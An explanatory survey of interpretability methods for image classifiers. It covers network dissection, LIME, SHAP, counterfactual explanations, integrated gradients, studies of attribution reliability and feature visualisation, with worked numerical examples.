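# Feature visualisation, network dissection and concept-based explanations of neural networks

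## Units, activations and concepts in a neural network

Interpretability research studies how to explain what machine-learning models do. The models are usually neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of a network can print these numbers, but there are too many for a person to follow. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) puts ResNet, a popular image classifier, at about 50 million learned numbers and ten billion arithmetic operations for a single picture. Researchers therefore look for shorter explanations. An input-output explanation accounts for a model's output in terms of its inputs and leaves out the steps between, while an internal explanation refers to those steps by describing the network's hidden activations, units or weights.

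Two works of 2017 shaped the internal approach for networks that process images. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) constructs an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels each part of a network with the concept that best fits its activity, chosen from a list of concepts that people have marked in photographs. Researchers had been constructing such images for hidden units since 2009, and before *Network Dissection*, human judges had found object detectors inside a network for recognising places.

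LIME and SHAP, two widely used input-output methods, only require running a model on chosen inputs, so they work with any model. Internal methods require access to the network's internals and describe parts of it that users never deal with. What do these explanations add to an account of inputs and outputs?

### Layers, channels and weights

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a network with the VGG-16 design, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" and "hangar". It has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The first layer receives the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and each later layer calculates new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last layer produces a score for each kind of scene.

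A convolutional layer uses kernels, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each kernel across the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products at each position. For example, a kernel might cover three by three pixels of a greyscale image, with weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over an evenly grey patch, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Where the left column is black (0) and the right column is white (1), the sum is 3, and over the mirror image of that patch it is −3. The kernel therefore responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the right. Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) describe the remaining steps in *CNN Explainer*, an interactive teaching tool. The network adds a learned constant, the bias, to each sum, then commonly applies the function max(0, x), which replaces negative results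 with zero. Training sets the weights from labelled examples.

The result at one position is an activation. The results at all positions, laid out as a picture, form an activation map, and the kernel and its map make up one channel of the layer. Each layer applies many kernels in parallel. The last convolutional layer of the scene classifier, conv5_3, has 512 channels. From the second layer on, a kernel spans all the channels of the layer below, and its weights determine how much each of those channels counts for or against a strong response. Between some layers the network shrinks its maps, a step called pooling, so late activation maps are coarse. Researchers enlarge them to the size of the photograph to see which region they cover.

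Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, describe a layer's activations as a cube with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. A cell of the cube is a neuron at one position, and a slice is a channel, which is the same detector at every position. "Unit" can mean either, but in work on image networks it usually means a channel. Bau and colleagues write the activation of a unit u as a function a_u(x, p) of the image x and the position p. In their scene classifier, unit 150 has high values where a photograph shows an airplane and low values almost everywhere else. The training data had no label for airplanes; the closest labels were scenes such as "airfield" and "runway".

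### Activations as a space

At one position in one image, conv5_3 produces 512 numbers. They form a vector, h = (a_1, …, a_512), which is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Olah and colleagues define activation space as the set of all possible combinations of activations. Each unit is an axis of this space, and its activation is the point's coordinate on that axis.

Any other weighted combination of units is also a direction. With weights v = (v_1, …, v_512), the activation along the direction is the sum v_1a_1 + … + v_512a_512. Suppose a layer had only two units, one that responds to snow and one that responds to trees, and a patch of snowy forest gave them the values 3 and 4. The activation along a direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. For bare snow, with values 5 and 0, it would be only 3. The direction responds most to the mixture, although neither unit does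 so alone. In a real network, Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics, and the image they built for the sum was a black-and-white mosaic.

Some writers count directions as units too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields one number for each input. Keeping "unit" for a neuron or channel and "direction" for a combination of them makes it possible to ask whether units are any easier to understand than other directions. People have doubted that they are for as long as the methods have existed. Olah and colleagues had already shown a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things, which in their example were animal faces and car bodies.

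### What "concept" means

In this literature, a concept is a category that people can name or recognise, such as "tree" or "striped", and that researchers compare with activations. Since Frege, philosophers have distinguished a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning or intension, which is what people understand by the name. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies this distinction to networks. He deliberately uses an undemanding definition, in which having a concept requires certain abilities but not consciousness or mental states. A network has the extension of "cat" if its activations distinguish cats from other things. To have the meaning, it must also represent some of what follows from being a cat, for instance that a cat is an animal with a head and, usually, fur.

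The methods work with a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to. Bau and colleagues (2017) treated "cat" as the set of pixels labelled "cat" in a collection of annotated images. A black pixel on a cat's left front leg counted as "cat", "leg" and "black".

A set of instances does not determine a single meaning. In Räz's example, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an airplane, and in most photographs the two cover the same pixels. Pictures of barred tubes that are not planes would distinguish these two interpretations, but others would remain possible. Räz connects this problem to Quine's indeterminacy of reference, the thesis that the situations in which people use a word never fully determine what it refers to.

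The label "airplane" on unit 150 is best read as a claim that the unit's high activations largely coincide with airplanes in the images tested. Bau and colleagues widened that test with ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled pictures. They used a cut-off on the unit's highest activation to distinguish airliners and warplanes from other objects. This was 85.6% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The result makes it much less likely that the match was an accident of the first set of photographs, but it does nothing to rule out that the unit responds to barred tubes, which airliners in ImageNet resemble as much as other airliners do.

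Names can also be too coarse to distinguish similar units. GoogLeNet, another image classifier, has several units for floppy ears, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that they appear to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. Other units may respond to things that people recognise at once but have no word for, such as the column of sunlight reflected on rippling water.

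Räz argues that these questions matter even when a network classifies new photographs correctly, because that success does not prove that its categories are useful. A model can predict well without representing its subject adequately, and successful networks still fail on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause gross errors.

### A familiar story about layers

Introductions to the subject commonly describe image networks as a hierarchy of concepts. In this account, the first layers of a classifier of cats, dogs and cows detect colours and textures, the middle layers combine these into eyes, ears and fur, and the last layers combine those into animals. Wang and colleagues give a similar account as background, in which early layers detect edges and late layers detect car headlights. Räz treats the account as one that researchers still have to verify. Its first claim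 is that the things a network detects change with depth, and its second is that the network builds the later ones out of the earlier ones.

There is direct evidence that the concepts matched by units change with depth. In AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers, Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominated the first two layers and that more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. In the VGG-16 scene classifier, units in conv5_1 matched 28 classes of object and 25 kinds of part, while units in conv5_3, two layers deeper, matched 51 classes of object and 22 kinds of part.

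Such counts depend on which concepts the researchers listed, and their list worked less well for the lower layers. Among units that human judges could interpret, the judges accepted the automatic label for 71% in AlexNet's fifth layer but only 37% in its first. The order of concepts across layers also varies between networks. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found the most units for objects and parts in the middle layers. Units do not necessarily follow this order during training either, since those in AlexNet's fifth layer became object detectors without first becoming texture detectors.

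The claim that a network builds complex concepts from simpler ones is harder to check. Researchers have to trace the weights between layers, or switch units off and observe what changes. A network may have units that respond to wheels in one layer and units that respond to cars in a later one without using the wheel units to detect cars.

### Two senses of "introspection"

Some writers call the inspection of a model's interior "introspection". *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (2019) uses the word for explanations that reveal a model's internal process, including visualised features, and contrasts them with "post-hoc rationalizations", in which a second network justifies the first one's output. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call an explanation introspective if its information comes from the process that made the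 decision, and a rationalisation if its maker knew no more than an outside observer would. They concede that a printout of every weight and activation would count as introspective but would not help anyone. They also regard many explanations drawn from inside a trained network as only partly introspective, because they are not guaranteed to reflect the operation that produced the decision.

In all of these methods, people inspect the network. Since 2024, researchers have also used "introspection" for a separate question, whether a language model can report on its own internal states. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same facts about it, but only on simple tasks. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness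 in Large Language Models*, inserted the activation pattern of a known concept into a model and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Some models could sometimes name the concept, though very unreliably. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that four models often mistook a leading prompt for tampering with their activations, which suggests that they detect something unusual rather than the tampering itself. A recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results mixed.

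Researchers can sometimes read information in a model's activations long before the model can report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a language model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence they had altered. Early in training, the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, no better than chance. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations found the sentence in 98.3% of trials. By the end of the model's initial training, its own answers were right 89.6% of the time. Feature visualisation and network dissection involve only this kind of reading by researchers, and don't use a model's statements as evidence.

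### One decision, or every input

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the network classified a particular photograph as "ski resort". A global explanation describes a model, or part of it, across all inputs. Gilpin and colleagues similarly distinguish between explaining how a network processes an input and explaining what information the network contains. They compare the first to tracing a program as it runs and the second to describing the program's data structures.

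The claim that unit 150 responds to airplanes is global in that it covers every photograph, but it describes only one of the 512 units in one layer. Oikarinen and colleagues state that an explanation of a unit should approximate, in terms people can understand, the function from any input to the unit's activation. The explanation has to indicate which inputs produce little or no activation as well as which produce strong activation, so a handful of pictures that all activate the unit strongly is not enough.

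Both input-output and internal explanations can be local or global, although the best-known input-output explanations are local and the best-known internal ones are global. LIME explains a single decision by running the model on altered copies of one input and fitting a simple formula to the results. An attribution map marks the parts of one image that most affected the output. But researchers have also fitted decision trees to a network's outputs over many sampled inputs, which gives a global input-output explanation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives a local internal explanation by sorting a layer's activations into a few groups for one particular picture, and another picture needs new groups. An attribution map and a labelled unit therefore differ both in scope and in whether they describe the network's internals, so if the labelled unit turns out to be more useful, the reason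 may be its wider scope and not the internal information.

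## What explanations of inputs and outputs can and cannot show

LIME and SHAP both score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's decision, though they calculate the scores differently. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision.

### LIME: a simple formula for one decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining any classifier. For a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as super-pixels. It then makes thousands of copies with some of the patches replaced by grey, and runs the model on every copy. LIME records each copy as a list z′, with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every grey one.

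LIME then looks for a simple function g that approximates the model's outputs on these copies. In general form, it minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the model, L is the error of the approximation, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. Usually g is a weighted sum, g(z′) = w_1z′_1 + w_2z′_2 + …, and the error is

L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

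Here z is the altered copy itself, D(x, z) is its distance from the original x, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The fitted weights w are the explanation. A large positive w_1 means the score tends to drop when patch 1 goes grey. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short enough to read.

To test whether LIME identifies the words a classifier uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken courses in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's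 explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The method can pick out snow because snow fills particular patches of a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that super-pixels could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", since the tone covers the whole picture and greying out one patch does not remove it from the rest.

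### SHAP: dividing up the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a classifier's score for "ski resort" is 0 when a photograph shows neither snow nor a mountain, 0.5 with snow alone, 0.1 with a mountain alone and 0.9 with both. Together, the two features raise the score by more than 0.5 + 0.1, so the amount snow adds depends on whether the mountain is already there. Snow adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, when it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9. Its Shapley value is the average over both orders, 0.65. The mountain adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to the full score of 0.9.

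With more features, the value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where M is the number of features, v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For two features, both fractions are 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers and a base value sum to the model's output. An absent feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its number does not fall.

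LIME generally lacks the first of these properties. In the ski-resort example, if the original photograph has weight 1 and the copies that lack one feature have weight 1/2, the best-fitting feature weights are 0.62 for snow and 0.22 for the mountain, which sum to 0.84 instead of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee found the one weighting of copies that makes LIME's fit return Shapley values. It gives a copy with k of the M features present the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) k (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. Their method, Kernel SHAP, uses this weighting and, like LIME, needs only the model's outputs.

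Both calculations depend on what "absent" means. An image network needs a value for every pixel, so removing the snow means replacing its pixels with other values. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. In practice, it usually fills in the other features with values from other examples, as if features varied independently. The resulting inputs can be unlike any in the training data. There are also 2^M sets to evaluate for M features, over a million for 20 features, so implementations estimate the values from a sample of sets.

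### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes to tell people what would have had to be different for a model to reach another result. Given an input x, a model f and a desired output y′, the method looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term draws the output towards y′, and the second keeps x′ close to x. The search repeatedly increases λ until the output is close enough to y′.

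One test used a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT entrance test. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48, the search looked for changes that would give an average prediction. When it measured the size of the changes by ordinary squared distance, it returned an LSAT score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6. When it used a distance that divides each change by how much the feature normally varies, it left the grade average unchanged and lowered the LSAT score to 32.4. The network and the student were the same both times, so the explanation depends partly on the chosen distance.

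For the two black students in the sample, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's output depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the output didn't depend on race, because it describes only one way to change the output. Photographs pose a further problem, because the nearest image with a different label is often an adversarial example, whose changes people can barely see.

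### Access, vocabulary and object

People often confuse three questions about an explanation method: what access to the model it needs, what vocabulary it uses, and what it explains. *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2021) examined ten classifications of such methods and found that several confused the part of the model under study with the form of the explanation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) treats access as a separate trait, called portability, and distinguishes the thing to be explained from whatever explains it.

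A method can use a network's weights and still produce an explanation that describes only inputs and outputs. Gradient attribution maps are an example. The simplest is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which gives the rate at which the class score S changes with each pixel's value. Software calculates it by working backwards through the network's layers, so it needs the weights. The resulting map is a picture of the input and doesn't show what any hidden unit detects. The counterfactual search for the law students also used the weights, because a standard gradient-based optimiser made it faster, but the explanation is given only in terms of grades, test scores and race.

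Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out a weakness of plain gradients. Let ReLU(x) stand for max(0, x), and take the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input:

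IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, this gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, because the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The attributions always sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

Other methods explain predictions in terms of concepts without looking inside the model. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes one that needs only the model's predictions and a set of examples with concept labels. Let h(x) be +1 if the model predicts "zebra" for picture x and −1 otherwise, and let c(x) be +1 if the picture shows stripes and −1 otherwise. The average of c(x) over the pictures that the model classifies as zebras measures how necessary stripes are for the prediction. The average of h(x) over the striped pictures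 measures how sufficient they are. If the model classifies 20 pictures as zebras and 18 of them show stripes, necessity is (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8. If there are 40 striped pictures, sufficiency is (18 − 22)/40 = −0.1.

These measures record only which concepts and predictions occur together. If dry grass appeared in exactly the same pictures as stripes, it would get the same two values, even if grass had no effect on the model's predictions.

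In *Beyond Attribution*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) explain a model's outputs by changing concepts in its inputs. To explain the label of a street scene, for example, their framework, UnCLE, has a generative model remove a child or a car from the picture and fill the gap plausibly. LIME, SHAP or another existing method then uses these edited pictures in place of pictures with grey patches. In checks with separate models, the edited texts and images met the requested conditions 96.8% of the time on average. The resulting explanations matched the models' behaviour 56.8% better on average than the same methods' usual explanations. UnCLE shows that model-agnostic methods can explain in terms of objects and topics as well as input features, whereas Søgaard (2021) had written that they all explain in terms of input features. However, the concepts come from the user or from other models, so a large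 effect from removing the child does not show that any unit in the network detects children.

"Concept-based" and "internal" are different properties of an explanation. Concept activation vectors are concept-based because they test a network for a concept the user chooses, and internal because they need a layer's activations to do so.

| Method | Access needed | Vocabulary | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
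| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Outputs on chosen inputs | Input features, such as patches or words | One decision |
| Counterfactual explanation | Outputs; gradients speed up the search | Input features | One decision |
| Gradient attribution map | Weights | Pixels | One decision |
| Necessity and sufficiency measures | Outputs and concept labels | Concepts | A model's predictions over a dataset |
| LIME or SHAP with UnCLE | Outputs and a generative model | Concepts | One decision |
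| Feature visualisation | Weights | Constructed images | A unit or direction |
| Network dissection | Activations and concept labels | Concepts | A unit |

### Two networks with the same answers

A very small example shows what inputs and outputs can leave open. Two networks each take two numbers, a and b, and have two hidden units:

- Network A: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which equals |a − b|.
- Network B: ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

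If a and b can only be 0 or 1, both networks output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, but their hidden units differ. In network A, one unit is active when a is larger than b, and the other when b is larger than a. In network B, one unit is active when at least one input is 1. The other is active only when both inputs are 1, and it then cancels the first.

Any method that runs the networks only on zeros and ones must give them the same explanation. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values of a and b are both 0 in either network. Changing one input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, and then changing the other lowers it by 1, whichever input is changed first. Yet setting either input alone back to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, so a Shapley value of zero does not mean that an input is irrelevant.

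The two networks' outputs can differ when the inputs are between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5), network A outputs 0 and network B outputs 1. Anyone who had examined the hidden units could have predicted this, because network A compares the inputs and network B adds them. Running both networks at (0.5, 0.5) would also have revealed the difference. In practice, it is hard to know which inputs to test, because a photograph has many thousands of inputs instead of two, and nobody can run a model on every possible picture.

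Running some networks on more inputs would not distinguish them. When a and b are never negative, as with pixel brightness, the network 2 ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) always outputs |a − b|, just as network A does, but it has a different set of hidden units.

Sundararajan and colleagues regard this insensitivity to a network's internal steps as desirable in an attribution method. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper on integrated gradients, had already stated that attributions should depend on what a network computes and not on how. The argument is that attribution means giving inputs credit for an output, a definition that does not mention the steps between. Also, training from different random starting points can produce different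 weights that implement the same function, and people affected by a decision should not get a different explanation for that reason. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy the axiom, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards from layer to layer by special rules, do not.

The axiom makes sense for a loan applicant who wants to know which facts counted, but it excludes the information an engineer needs to understand how the network reaches its answer. It applies to the two versions of |a − b| but not to networks A and B, whose outputs differ at (0.5, 0.5).

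### How reliable the attributions are

Attribution methods often disagree even about how a model's inputs affect its outputs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Nearly all compared several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a follow-up study, 24 data scientists responded to conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

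Some disagreement between the methods is unavoidable because they define credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. For the inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, since raising the second would change nothing. Shapley values split it equally, since neither input produces anything without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

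Other failures are harder to explain as differences of definition. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attribution maps before and after. A map that explains what the network learned should change. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of the values soon became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which copies the picture's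 structure into the map. Someone judging by eye could mistake such a map for a sensible explanation even when the network is untrained.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these tests depends on the images used. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, producing maps that highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to be cautious about a method, but not proof that the method is insensitive to the model on every task.

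*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a large class of methods cannot guarantee answers to some of the questions people use them for. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

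In a model with one feature, completeness fixes the feature's attribution as f(x) minus the average baseline output. If the baseline is x = 0 with an output of 0, and the output at x = 1 is 1, then the attribution at x = 1 is 1. The output may be rising or falling at that point, so a positive attribution does not show that a further increase in the feature would raise it. The proof extends this to any two ways the model might behave near x. If the class of models is flexible enough, it contains a model with each behaviour near x whose values farther away give both models the same attribution. A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart, and any rule for guessing has a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate that sum to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

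The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, so attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data. On images, all the methods were comparable to guessing, though the features were single pixels, and people usually read attribution maps by region.

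Plain gradients are reliable for very small changes to the input, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients are not. Gradients do miss the effects of larger changes, as in the flat part of 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Bilodeau and colleagues advise researchers to state precisely what they want to know and then run the model many times to test it. For example, researchers who want to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis can vary the watermark directly. The theorem therefore counts against summarising a model's behaviour in one number per feature, but not against evidence from inputs and outputs in general.

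Deletion, a common test for comparing attribution methods, has a similar weakness. It replaces the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest with a filler and measures how fast the model's score drops. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared over 15 methods on a ResNet image classifier and found that the ranking of methods depended heavily on the filler. They proved that this happens even for linear models. Take f = 2x_1 + x_2 at the input (0.1, 1). Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 0.2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second appears more important. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the output twice as much through the first. Zeros therefore favour methods that multiply gradients by the input, while noise favours plain gradients.

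Insertion, the reverse test, starts from filler and restores the highest-ranked pixels. Its rankings were more stable, but 80% of its score came from images unlike those the network had been trained on. Picard and colleagues found that the usual fillers either left information in the picture or made the picture unnatural. Borrowing from feature visualisation, they optimised an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer were close to zero, and used that image as the filler. It balanced these two problems better than the existing fillers, but it requires access to the network's hidden layers.

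## Feature visualisation: building the input that most activates a unit

The filler image that Picard and colleagues used came from a search for pixels that push a layer's activations towards zero. Feature visualisation usually searches in the opposite direction. It constructs an image that raises a chosen unit's activation as far as possible, so that people can look at the image and judge what the unit responds to. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and software adjusts the image instead:

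1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Run the network on x and record the unit's activation, a(x).
3. Calculate the gradient ∂a/∂x, as for a gradient attribution map but with the unit's activation in place of the class score.
4. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is a small step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising.

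Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under the name activation maximisation. They looked for

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where the norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without this limit, the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images.

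Their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit, and most runs ended with roughly the same pattern. When they tested each unit's pattern on the other units, it mostly activated only the unit they had made it for.

### A unit with a known answer

For a unit in the first layer, the best image follows from a formula. Before the network applies max(0, x), the activation is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias:

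a(x) = w·x + b = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ + b,

where θ is the angle between the weights and the image, both seen as vectors. Since the norm of the image is fixed, only the angle can change, and the activation is highest when θ is 0. The solution is x* = ρw/‖w‖, a copy of the unit's weights scaled to the permitted size.

The edge-detecting kernel with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right has norm √6. If mid-grey counts as 0, the patch of that norm with the highest weighted sum is the kernel itself, which is dark on the left and bright on the right and gives 6. A patch of the same norm with all its brightness in one pixel on the right gives only √6, about 2.4. The gradient is w for every image, so each step adds another faint copy of the kernel until its pattern is much stronger than the noise.

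In deeper layers, the gradient depends on the image because max(0, x) switches units on and off. There is no formula for the best image, and the search may stop at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

### Choosing a target

*Feature Visualization* lists several quantities that the search can maximise. In the table, p is a position in the image and S_k is the network's score for class k.

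| Target | Quantity maximised |
|---|---|
| Neuron | a_u(x, p) at one position p |
| Channel | Σ_p a_u(x, p) |
| Whole layer | Σ_u Σ_p a_u(x, p)² |
| Class score | S_k |
| Class probability | exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j) |

Olah and colleagues used the channel target for most of their images. This target is higher when a pattern repeats at many positions in the image. A direction target works the same way but uses a weighted sum of several channels instead of a single channel.

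The layer target produces the images known as DeepDream. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made them in *Inceptionism* by starting from a photograph instead of noise. Because the layer target squares each activation a, and the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, the units that are already most active have the most influence on each step. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each step made it look more like one, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky.

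Softmax converts class scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A class's probability makes a poor target because changes to an image can raise it without adding more of the class. Suppose three classes all have a score of 2, so each has a probability of one third. Raising the score for "dog" to 4 gives "dog" a probability of 79%, but so does lowering the other two scores to 0. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising the class score instead, and they note that softmax may also be harder to optimise.

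The search can also minimise a unit's activation. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* shows a GoogLeNet unit whose maximising image contains wheels and whose minimising image contains something like eyes.

### Where the noise comes from

On a large classifier, the plain procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit strongly. These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why they form, but suspect that the cause is pooling and strided convolutions, in which the kernel moves more than one pixel at a time.

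For example, a kernel three pixels wide that moves along a row with a stride of two pixels covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each affect two outputs, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 each affect only one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at every other pixel, which gives a checkerboard pattern in two dimensions. Every step of the search adds some of this pattern to the image.

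One remedy is to penalise fine detail, by maximising a(x) − λR(x), where R measures the detail and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of ten pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 9, while a row of five dark pixels followed by five bright ones has a total variation of 1. The penalty removes noise but also discourages genuine edges. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback.

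Researchers also shift, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts before calculating each gradient, so that the search maximises the average activation over these transformations. Stripes one pixel wide may raise the activation in one position and lower it after a shift of one pixel, so they add little to the average activation, whereas an eye remains recognisable after such a shift.

A stronger remedy uses a learned prior, a model of what real images look like. For example, researchers can train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and then search over those numbers instead of pixels. This gives the most photorealistic results.

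### Searching in the Fourier basis

Olah and colleagues' own main technical contribution was to change the coordinates of the search. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones a couple of pixels wide. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. The search adjusts a list of numbers z, one for each wave, and builds the image as

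x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and w ⊙ z multiplies each number by a scale factor that is larger for broader waves. They chose the factors to give all frequencies equal energy in z, and removed the correlations between colours as well.

The scale factor applies twice, once in the gradient with respect to z and once when the software rebuilds the image. If the factor is 1/f for a wave of frequency f, a step of plain gradient ascent changes a wave with ten times the frequency by a hundredth as much, given equal gradients. Broad shapes therefore appear early, and fine detail develops only if the gradient keeps pointing towards it.

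This change of coordinates, known as preconditioning, keeps the same maxima but can change which one the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. It seemed to reduce the noise even without the other remedies. Their standard recipe combined it with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling by up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

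### Weak and strong priors

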